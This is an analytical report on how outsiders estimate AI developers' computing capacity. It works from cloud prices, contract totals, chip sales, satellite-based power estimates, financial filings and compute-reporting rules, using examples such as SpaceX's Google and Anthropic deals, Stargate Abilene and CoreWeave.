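OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, enough to rent 4.3 million H100-equivalents for a whole year at $1.34 an hour each, or 1.3 million at $4.50. Both prices are realistic. The lower is Epoch AI's central assumption for cloud contracts that Meta signed in 2025, and the higher is what Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX. An outsider can know a developer's bill exactly and still be wrong about its compute by a factor of three. Getting the timing wrong, or adding up what several companies pay for the same chips, can cause errors just as large.

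### The price of an hour of computing

SpaceX disclosed both the monthly fee and the number of chips in its deal with Google, so outsiders can work out the price. If the 110,000 chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100-equivalents:

$920 million × 12 ÷ (280,000 × 8,760) ≈ $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour

For Meta's 2025 contracts, Epoch assumed a price of $1.20 to $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour. It started from an August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found prices of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, a Blackwell chip that counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch allowed for a small discount because Meta's contracts were unusually long. At Epoch's midpoint of $1.34, Google's payments would imply about 940,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the likely number.

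Contract length explains part of the gap. Google's deal nominally runs for 33 months, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026). SpaceX can count on only about six months of full payments, so it has reason to charge closer to a short-term price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour, 27 percent more than Epoch's $1.34.

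Scarcity explains more. By March 2026 the same one-year contract cost $2.35. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew three- to fourfold. Google called its SpaceX rental "bridge capacity" for surging demand, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*.

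That still leaves a factor of 1.9 between $2.35 and $4.50. Google's fee also covers ordinary processors and memory, but these would have to make up nearly half the bill for the AI chips alone to cost $2.35. A better explanation may be that few sellers could supply 110,000 new chips in one block within months. Digital Citizen put the going rate for a B200, another Blackwell chip, at about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in mid-2026. Google had agreed to pay about $11.46 an hour per chip, roughly double that rate.

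SpaceX charges Anthropic less per unit of computing. Fortune's figure of 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month works out to about $3.26 per H100-equivalent-hour, if the Colossus 2 portion consists of GB200s. Much of this difference probably comes from the mix of chips, since about 200,000 of Anthropic's are older Hoppers. If Anthropic pays $2.35 an hour for each Hopper, it pays about $9.90 an hour for each of the others, which is fairly close to Google's price.

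Converting newer chips into H100-equivalents can understate their value. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in 8-bit computing speed with growth in capacity for agentic inference, which is running models that carry out long tasks. Inference capacity grew 4.6 times, while computing speed grew 2.6 times. A company that mainly runs models for customers may therefore pay more per H100-equivalent for a Blackwell than for a Hopper.

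Market prices kept rising after Google signed:

| Date | Type of price | Chip | Per chip-hour | Per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | H100 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | H100 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| Mid-2026 | Rental-market data | B200 | $5.50–5.80 | About $2.20–2.30 |
| September 2026 | Trading platform | B200 | $6.75 | About $2.70 |
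| October 2026 | Nebius, on demand | B300 | $9.50 | About $3.80 |
| Late November 2026 | Implied rental price | B300 | $10.85 | About $4.30 |

정 (2026) reports the September price, which is from the trading platform Ornn, in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives the price charged by Nebius, a neocloud, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the November price. By November, Google's $11.46 was only about 6 percent above the market rate for a B300.

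The choice of index matters even for one chip in one month. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Dividing the same rental bill by the advertised price instead of the transaction price gives an estimate of 22 percent fewer chips. SemiAnalysis combines both kinds of evidence. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of cloud and marketplace prices, supplemented by surveys of contract prices.

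None of these indexes shows what a large developer pays on average, because contracts signed in 2025 generally keep their old prices. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, including $5.0 billion from short-term commitments. Here is what that bill would rent at different prices:

| Price assumed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| $1.34 for everything | 3.3 million |
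| $3.26 for everything | 1.4 million |
| $3.26 for short-term compute, $1.34 for the rest | 2.3 million |

I would trust the mixed price most, although both prices are guesses and some of the bill was for things other than chips. When prices rise, spending can also grow faster than compute. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives OpenAI's growth as threefold. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled in a year while the average price it paid rose by half, its compute would grow by a factor of only about 2.7.

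### Turning a contract total into a yearly rate

News reports usually give a contract's full value, as in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). For a contract with level payments, the conversion is simple:

yearly rate = total payments ÷ years of payment

$30.4 billion ÷ 2.75 years ≈ $11 billion a year

Mistaking the $30.4 billion for one year's bill would inflate the chip estimate by a factor of 2.75. Also using a price of $1.34 an hour would give 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than nine times the likely number and more than Meta owned at the end of 2025.

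If Google gave notice at the start of January, it would pay only about $5.5 billion at the full rate. That matters for a forecast of 2028, but not for an estimate of how many chips Google rents now.

The division works here because Google pays the same fee every month from October 2026. Reuters reported a reduced fee before then, while SpaceX was still adding capacity. In other contracts the build-up takes much longer, so the average rate is a poor guide to the early months.

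Meta's cloud deals show how large this error can be. Epoch AI lists publicly reported contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that would together cost Meta about $7–8 billion a year if the Oracle deal runs for six years. At $1.34 an hour each, $7.5 billion would rent about 640,000 H100-equivalents for a year. But CoreWeave's accounts suggested that Meta was still paying at most about a third of the full rate in early 2026, so Epoch gave a 25 percent chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025. Its midpoint for Meta's spending was $1.06 billion a year, enough to rent about 91,000 H100-equivalents.

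Dividing each contract's value by its length would have given seven times as much rented compute as Epoch's estimate, raising the total for Meta's AI lab from 1 million H100-equivalents to about 1.5 million.

Dividing a total by the number of years is even less useful when payments start years after signing, as they do for most unfinished data centers. It is also misleading when the total combines 5-year and 20-year commitments. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations average about $47 billion a year through 2045, well below what it owes in the next 12 months and well above what it owes in a typical year after 2030. For a total like this, outsiders need the yearly payment schedule and have to separate spending on compute from spending on buildings and power.

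A fast-growing company's bill for a single year needs adjusting too. If spending grows smoothly by a factor of g each year, then:

spending rate at year-end = year's total × ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g)

Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew by a factor of 2.7 from 2024 to 2025, so this method puts its annual rate at the end of 2024 at 1.58 times that year's $2.5 billion, or about $4 billion. Epoch considers anything from $2.5 billion to $5 billion possible, because spending may have grown in bursts.

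### Chips that are sold but not yet running

A tenant usually starts paying a cloud company when the chips are ready to use, so a cloud bill mostly reflects working chips. Estimates based on chip sales or capex have to allow for deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI assumes a lag of 0.5 to 2 quarters.

The evidence for that range is thin. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Installation is only the last step, though, because Nvidia often books the sale earlier, when a server builder receives the chip.

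A lag of a few months between a chip's sale and its use matters because sales are growing fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. If the world's stock of chips had been growing by 20 percent a year, a two-quarter lag would have left only about 9 percent of it idle.

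Using one typical lag for every chip can also mislead. In an extreme example from Epoch, two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running almost immediately. If the total sold triples each year, 56 percent of all chips sold are running at any time. Applying the one-year lag to every chip would give 33 percent, which underestimates running compute by 40 percent.

The lag between buying chips and installing them can lengthen across the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months. Epoch argues that sustained growth in chip sales is evidence against a severe bottleneck in the recent past, since customers won't keep buying chips they can't install. That reasoning is weaker for the latest quarter or two, because customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply.

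Deployment lag affects even estimates based on power. By Epoch's figures, a megawatt of IT power can run Hopper chips equivalent to about 690 H100s, or Blackwell chips equivalent to about 1,210. An estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 therefore depends on how many of the Blackwells sold that year were already installed.

### Counting at one layer of the chain

Suppose an investment vehicle spends $6 billion to build a cluster of 150,000 H100-equivalents, or $40,000 each including the building. It rents the whole cluster to a cloud company for $9 billion over five years. The cloud company rents it to a developer for $11 billion over the same period.

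Each deal might make a headline, and the three headlines would add up to $26 billion. At $40,000 each, that would buy 650,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as exist. Any one of the three figures gives the right answer with the right price:

| Layer | Payment | Price at that layer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $6 billion to build | $40,000 each | 150,000 |
| Cloud company | $9 billion in rent | $1.37 an hour | 150,000 |
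| Developer | $11 billion in rent | $1.67 an hour | 150,000 |

The rule is to count at only one layer of the chain, using that layer's price. An outsider who divided the developer's $11 billion by the cloud company's price of $1.37 would get about 183,000 chips, which is 22 percent too high, even though the cluster is counted only once.

Loans and investments help pay for a cluster, so adding them to its cost counts the same cluster twice. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's $50 billion program of American infrastructure. An outsider who added the two figures would get nearly $100 billion.

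Chip sales are best for estimating the world total, ownership for showing which companies control the hardware, and use for estimating how much compute a developer can put into research. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents. That total already includes most of the 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic used, so adding the two figures would count those chips twice.

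An outsider can still combine different kinds of evidence, as long as every figure measures the same layer. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from different evidence, but both measure use. DeepMind's total excludes the chips that Google rents to other companies. Otherwise, the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic would be counted in both DeepMind's total and Anthropic's.

### Two tests of estimates based on spending

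Estimating compute from spending worked well for OpenAI at the end of 2025. It gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6 percent below the estimate from power capacity. The two estimates use fairly independent evidence, because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, while the $16.3 billion figure for its cloud bill comes from press reports.

If OpenAI's spending followed the smooth growth curve described above, it had reached about $24 billion a year by December 2025. A result of 1.64 million then implies a price of about $1.70 an hour, which is plausible for the time. Dividing the $16.3 billion by that price without adjusting for growth would have given only about 1.1 million.

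The spending and power models agree partly by luck. The spending model's 90 percent range runs from 1.14 million to 2.41 million, and a year earlier its central estimate was 32 percent above the power model's. Epoch relies on the power model because estimating from a yearly bill requires assumptions about both growth and price.

Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate because its 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was 42 percent of OpenAI's, while its estimated power capacity was about 75 percent of OpenAI's. If Anthropic paid the same $1.70 an hour and its spending grew smoothly, its spending would imply about 720,000 H100-equivalents, 40 percent below Epoch's power-based estimate of 1.19 million.

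Epoch suggests several explanations, and some can account for more of the gap than others:

- **Less efficient chips.** Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power, and they do less computing per megawatt than the rest. Allowing for this lowers Anthropic's compute only to 68 percent of OpenAI's.
- **Late growth.** Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, or $12 billion a year. If it was already spending at that rate in December, 1.19 million H100-equivalents would have cost it about $1.15 an hour each.
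- **Cheaper chips.** A price of $1.15 is about a third below OpenAI's. That is plausible for a company that rents so many of Amazon's and Google's own chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, though Anthropic mostly used other chips in 2025.
- **Different accounting.** Epoch AI assembled the $6.8 billion from reports of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity may cover something broader.

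Anthropic's bills from Amazon also suggest that its use of Amazon's chips grew late in the year or that it paid low prices. The bills came to $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, which relied on unnamed sources. That is a rate of about $3.5 billion a year. Epoch thinks Anthropic was renting 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips from Amazon by the end of the year. At $1.34 an hour for each H100-equivalent, those would cost $5.9–8.2 billion a year.

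The Trainium chips are also a good reason to trust Epoch's 1.19 million over the lower figure of 720,000. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and that a Mississippi site, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000. If Anthropic had only 720,000 in total, these two sites would leave only about 50,000 for the TPUs and Nvidia chips it also rented in large numbers.

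Most of the remaining uncertainty about Anthropic comes from the power figure in OpenAI's memo. The share of Trainium2 chips matters less, since raising it from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Estimating one developer's compute from its spending can go badly wrong if the price comes from another developer, even in the same year.

### How each arrangement biases an estimate

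The sizes below come from particular companies or invented examples, so they indicate scale but aren't standard corrections. A company may also have several of these arrangements at once. For instance, if it leases its buildings and has chips in storage, an estimate based on capex will contain two errors that partly cancel.

| Arrangement | Estimation route | Direction and rough size | Correction |
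|---|---|---|---|
| Building on an operating lease | Capex | Too low, by up to 35% if the tenant owns no buildings | Assume a larger share of capex goes to equipment |
| Campus owned by a special-purpose vehicle | Capex | Too low, by about 7% for Meta | The same, for the years of construction |
| Longer assumed life for buildings | Capex | Too low, by about 8% for Microsoft in 2026 | Raise the equipment share, from 67% to 72% for Microsoft |
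| Chips on an operating lease from a vehicle | Capex | Too low, by 41% in the xAI example | Add what the vehicle paid for the chips |
| Loan to a company's own chip-owning subsidiary | Capex plus loan | Too high, by 70–90% of the purchases the loan funds | Ignore the loan |
| Supplier's investment in a customer | Funding plus capex | Too high, by 20% in the neocloud example | Count only the purchases |
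| Supplier's shares given to a customer | Chip sales | Too low, by 10–26% in the AMD example | Use the price after the discount |
| Lease guarantee | Guarantee counted as spending | Too high, by the whole amount | Count nothing |
| Signed lease not yet started | Lease total counted as current compute | Too high, by the whole amount | Count nothing until the chips are running |
| Multi-year cloud contract | Cloud spending | Too high, by 2.75 times if one year's bill is confused with Google's total | Use the payments for the year, and check whether capacity is still building up |
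| Expensive short-term rental | Cloud spending | Too high, by 3.4 times for Google at Meta's 2025 price | Match the price to the date, term and chip |
| Cheap custom chips | Cloud spending | Too low, by about 40% for Anthropic at OpenAI's price | Use a lower price and check it against power |
| Chips sold but not yet installed | Chip sales or capex | Too high, by 25–67% for the world at the end of 2025 | Apply a lag of 0.5 to 2 quarters |
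| Chain of rentals | Payments added across layers | Too high, by 4.3 times for the invented cluster | Count at one layer |
| Any of these | Power | Little effect on a site's total, but the wrong company may get the credit | Identify the tenant and the user |

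## Checking estimates against chip sales, buildings, power and loan documents

A lease or a special-purpose vehicle changes which company reports a purchase, but someone still has to buy the chips from a chip maker and run them in a building with power and cooling. Outsiders can check the chip sales, buildings and power supply without knowing who paid. Heavy borrowing can also help outsiders, because lenders and shareholders often demand figures that a company spending its own cash would keep private.

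### Chip sales as an upper limit

Nvidia books a sale whether the buyer pays with its own cash, a loan or an investor's money, so the Nvidia chips that all companies own can't add up to more than Nvidia has sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Most of those chips have a known owner. Epoch AI attributes about 60 percent of them to the five hyperscalers and at least 3 percent to xAI, and tracks CoreWeave and Chinese buyers separately. Roughly a quarter, about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, belongs to owners it can't list individually. Chips held by an off-balance-sheet vehicle that nobody has linked to a technology company are probably counted in that quarter.

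Any hidden chips would be only part of the unassigned quarter. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also mentions dozens of neoclouds, and "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States, which accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch also estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small cloud companies. If hidden chips matched all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, they would make up more than half of the unassigned quarter. That seems very unlikely, but the quarter could easily include a few hundred thousand hidden chips.

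The limit is much less useful for estimating who uses the chips. The five developers that Epoch tracks were using about 6.2 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that all chip makers had sold. Any one of them could have been renting far more from a hyperscaler without changing the total sold.

The estimates are weaker for custom chips, especially Amazon's Trainium, because Epoch's count depends on Amazon's own disclosures. Amazon put its total at 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 920,000 H100-equivalents. Buildings offer some support, since Epoch's estimates for two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi total about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch leaves out Meta's own chips, which it believes Meta made in fairly small numbers in 2025.

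### From satellite images to megawatts

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, permits and satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Epoch says three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

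The cooling equipment gives the best clue to a site's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, measures them, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch calculates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

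At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons a minute, that is 212 megawatts.

Few sites allow such a clean comparison. Where Epoch had another estimate, its cooling model's results were 77 to 118 percent of that value. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so its errors on new sites could be larger. Epoch expects the model to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

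Other researchers would have trouble repeating these satellite-based estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its methodology but not detailed instructions for analyzing the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies.

### One building at Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene has eight similar buildings, so one is enough to show the method. Rows of chillers with 24 fans each stand beside it. Epoch estimated the campus's power from six sources, including the chillers, reported chip numbers and company statements. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Crusoe, the developer, had reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, so Epoch's figure implies an overhead of about 43 percent.

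The chips give a second route to the same number. Epoch thinks each building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips or their equivalent. Each GB200 accounts for 1,833 watts of server power, and networking and other computing equipment add 14 percent:

50,000 × 1,833 watts × 1.14 ≈ 104 megawatts

50,000 × 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip ≈ 127,000 H100-equivalents

Eight such buildings hold about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI noticed that Oracle's September figure of 618 megawatts for six buildings works out to exactly 103 megawatts each, the figure Epoch had used. The match confirms that Epoch was using the right measure of power, but Oracle and Crusoe were probably quoting the same design figure, so Oracle's number isn't an independent measurement.

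Dates are harder to establish than capacity. In September 2025, Epoch judged the first building finished partly because cars were parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. It assumed the last two buildings would take seven months, as an earlier one had from a similar stage. Oracle had given no date, so a quarter of Epoch's current estimate for the campus depends on that assumption.

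The physical evidence also helps clarify a confusing press figure. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. The number of chips fits eight buildings of 50,000, but the spending is about twice what Epoch's estimate implies. Epoch puts the cost at less than $50,000 per chip with networking, or about $20 billion in total. An outsider who divided the $40 billion by $37,500 per chip would have expected more than a million chips.

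However, a close match can be weak evidence. Cleanview, a data company, lists about 1,180 megawatts of gas turbines for the site, and eight buildings would draw 1,176 megawatts. But Cleanview's total includes "up to" 29 turbines from one large order, some of which could have gone elsewhere. Epoch's images from September 2025 showed ten turbines in place or under construction.

### How well the checks agree

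CoreWeave offers the best test of a whole fleet. Its *Prospectus* for the March 2025 share sale disclosed more than 250,000 chips and more than 360 megawatts of active power at the end of 2024. From the growth in both that year, Epoch calculated that each new chip used 1,472 watts of IT power. Nvidia's server specifications, with the usual allowance for other equipment, give 1,454 watts. The close match is good evidence that CoreWeave's megawatts exclude cooling.

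For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity but not how many chips it had. Capacity reached 850 megawatts by December, and Epoch used Nvidia's sales mix to estimate which chips were using the additional power. This produced an estimate of about 497,000 working chips, or 781,000 H100-equivalents. If Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and customers pay for 80 percent of the hours, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion that year, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

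| Comparison | First estimate | Second estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling at a Google building in Omaha | 210.5 MW, from the fans | 212 MW, from a permit | Under 1% |
| IT power of one Abilene building | 104 MW, from the chips | 103 MW, from Crusoe | 1% |
| CoreWeave's IT power per Hopper chip | 1,472 W, from its disclosures | 1,454 W, from specifications | 1% |
| CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 | $4.93 billion, from Epoch's fleet estimate | $5.1 billion, reported | 3% |
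| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents, from power | 1.64 million, from spending | 6% |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 384,000 H100-equivalents, from power | 506,000, from spending | 32% |

The revenue check is less precise than the 3 percent gap suggests. Most of CoreWeave's customers have take-or-pay contracts, so they pay for chips even when the chips are idle. If they paid for every hour instead of 80 percent of hours, a fleet 17 percent smaller would bring in the same $5.1 billion.

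Epoch also compared CoreWeave's compute per megawatt with Abilene's and got 734,000 H100-equivalents for CoreWeave's fleet, close to its estimate of 781,000. The comparison seems to mistakenly use 590 megawatts for four Abilene buildings, which matches their facility power, while Epoch's page for the site lists 412 megawatts of IT power. Using 412 megawatts and assuming CoreWeave added only Blackwell chips in 2025 gives a fleet of about 855,000 H100-equivalents, 9 percent above Epoch's estimate. Some of the difference arises because CoreWeave was still adding Hoppers that year.

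### What borrowing and share sales bring into the open

CoreWeave depends on borrowed money more than almost any other large owner of AI chips, yet outsiders know its fleet unusually well. The width of Epoch's 90 percent range for CoreWeave's working chips at the end of 2025 is only about 6 percent of its estimate. The figure is 32 percent for the chips Google owns and 42 percent for Meta's. Google and Meta paid for most of their chips from their own profits.

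Part of the reason is that CoreWeave does little besides renting out AI chips, while Google and Meta have other large businesses. But CoreWeave also had to convince investors that it could pay its debts, and it and other companies raising money have disclosed a lot in the process:

| Who disclosed it | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, to sell shares | Over 250,000 chips in 32 data centers; 360 MW active and about 1,300 MW under contract; Microsoft as its largest customer; an OpenAI contract worth up to $11.55 billion |
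| CoreWeave, to lenders and shareholders | Which loans pay for chips for particular customer contracts; over 850 MW in 43 data centers by the end of 2025 |
| SpaceX, to sell shares | About 1,000 MW at its two Colossus sites; Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month and its right to leave |
| Meta's partners, to sell bonds | Hyperion's rent, power and guarantee |
| Hut 8, a landlord, to its shareholders | The megawatts, length and value of its leases, but not always the tenant |

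The 2025 figures come from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Lockwood, a researcher, keeps a list that matches CoreWeave's loans to the contracts they serve, including one for OpenAI.

A landlord's disclosures can add detail about a tenant's plans. According to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets*, CoreWeave had contracted 590 megawatts from Core Scientific, nearly half of CoreWeave's total, at six sites built or planned as bitcoin mines. Core Scientific told its investors when it expected to finish the work.

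SpaceX's filings helped outsiders estimate the compute it rents as well as the compute it owns. Epoch used the growth in its spending on infrastructure and cloud computing to estimate that xAI was probably renting no more than about 120,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The filings also made the company's contracts look less firm. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the 90-day exit terms in the passage that Willison quoted and in Google's deal that the two customers had to pay at most about $9 billion of a $75 billion headline total.

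Even so, companies decide what to include in their filings. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that an earlier draft put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, and that SpaceX removed the figure. It almost certainly excludes the chips, since in Epoch's cost model servers and networking cost $26 million per megawatt and construction costs $12 million.

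SpaceX's "approximately 1.0 gigawatt" isn't clearly defined either. By Epoch's figures, the 450,000 chips it was known to have at the two sites in spring 2026 would need about 830 megawatts of IT power. The stated gigawatt may include cooling, or chips that outsiders hadn't counted. A compute estimate that treats all of it as IT power could be about 20 percent too high.

These companies disclosed more when they sold shares than when they borrowed. CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion of debt by the end of 2024, but it published a full account of its fleet only in its March 2025 prospectus, which Bisnow said provided "new transparency". The terms of xAI's chip leases from Valor likewise stayed private for seven months, until SpaceX prepared to sell shares. Private lenders can demand detailed figures without publishing them, so a private developer that rents from a private vehicle may disclose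 even less than a public company using its own cash, whose annual accounts at least show its total capex.

### Where the checks fail

Large campuses are easy to see from above, but much of the world's compute is elsewhere. By December 3, 2026, Epoch had analyzed sites holding about 46 percent of the world's compute (range 30 to 79 percent). Data centers below 100 megawatts often escape notice, and CoreWeave's 43 data centers averaged about 20 megawatts at the end of 2025. Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio is spread across tents, Meta's own buildings and rented space in shared data centers, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch had to use land records and turbine permits as well as images to estimate its power.

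One of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but Epoch's cooling model doesn't work on these buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's own disclosures are therefore the main evidence for both the chips and the building.

Even when outsiders know a site's power, they still have to guess which chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will grow by two-thirds by late 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its compute grows 4.5 times. New cooling units could confirm the growth in power, but most of the projected growth in compute comes from assumptions about Google's future chips. Epoch chooses likely chips for a site using its own estimates of what each company has bought, so its compute estimates for buildings aren't fully independent of its estimates from chip sales.

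Some landlords don't name their tenants. In May, Hut 8 (2026) announced a 15-year lease for 352 megawatts of IT power in Texas, worth at least $9.8 billion. It described the tenant only as "high-investment-grade", and Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported that it declined to give the name. The rent comes to about $1.9 million a year per megawatt, in line with Hyperion's, so the capacity figure is believable. The description suggests a hyperscaler rather than a young AI company, but outsiders can't tell from it which company's total should include the site.

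On December 1, Hut 8 (2026) announced another lease, for 18 years and $7.2 billion, with an unnamed "Developer of Frontier AI Models". EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reported that the site would have about 200 megawatts of utility power and be completed in the second quarter of 2027. If the whole facility draws 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, a typical ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it could hold 130,000 to 190,000 H100-equivalents using 2025 chips. Only a few companies fit that description of the tenant, but an outsider who picked the wrong one would overestimate that company's compute and underestimate the actual tenant's.

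Hut 8 disclosed more about an earlier deal. Boardroom Alpha, which summarizes company filings, lists a 245-megawatt lease to Fluidstack at River Bend, with Google backing the rent. But Fluidstack rents computing to others, so even a named tenant may not be the final user.

Satellite images don't show chips in storage. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had about 71,000 H100-equivalents waiting for power at the end of 2025, roughly 8 percent of its total. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, which Epoch leaves out of its sales figures because it hadn't been sold. Chips can also be missing from a building that looks finished, as they were at Abilene in spring 2026.

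Forecasts are even less reliable, because plans change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Epoch AI reports that Microsoft took the neighboring 900-megawatt site.

It is worth using several checks because they mostly fail in different cases. For example, sales figures include chips in storage, which draw no power, and a landlord's filings may list small sites that nobody has found in aerial or satellite images. The hardest fleet to measure would be made up of custom chips spread across many small leased halls, where both the developer and its landlords were private companies.

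### Rules on debt and leases

Better accounting rules could make some of this evidence easier to find. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to require most public companies to put their contractual obligations in a single table and describe off-balance-sheet arrangements in a separate section. It dropped both requirements in November 2020, reasoning that most of the information was already elsewhere in the accounts. Outsiders now often have to collect leases, purchase commitments and guarantees from different footnotes, which makes it easier to count the same obligation twice.

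In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, adopted a rule that will make public companies split expense lines such as research and development into staff pay, depreciation and other costs. The rule is scheduled to apply to fiscal years that begin after mid-December 2026. It could help outsiders estimate Google's and Meta's compute, because both companies' research costs combine salaries with the cost of chips they own. It would reveal less about developers that rent chips, because their cloud bills aren't depreciation.

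Credit-rating agencies can adjust a company's debt without waiting for new rules, as Moody's said it might for Hyperion. If Meta had to include the campus in its accounts, as the lawmakers and investors who criticized its accounting want, its reported debt would rise by about $27 billion and its capex would include the buildings. Outsiders would know no more about the number of chips inside, and anyone who kept applying the old chip share to Meta's higher capex would overestimate its chip purchases. Outsiders can also infer almost nothing about how many chips CoreWeave has from its $16.6 billion of ordinary bonds. CoreWeave has disclosed the bonds in full, but they aren't tied to particular equipment or customers.

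### What a compute-reporting duty would add and cost

The United States came close to requiring companies to report their AI computing power to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of each very large AI cluster from the company that owned or was building it. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule had taken effect.

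The order's threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second at one data center. Counted in 8-bit operations, that is:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100-equivalents

One building at Abilene is about 2.5 times as large. But CoreWeave's data centers averaged only about 18,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a threshold applied to each site could have missed much of its computing capacity. A duty based on a company's total capacity would avoid this.

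Existing laws require some related information. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much computing they used to train each one. These records cover individual models, and final training runs account for only a small part of the computing some developers use for research. A 2024 EU regulation requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report that power every year, but the figure includes ordinary servers, and the European Commission publishes only combined totals. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers based on training compute but doesn't require them to report how many chips they have.

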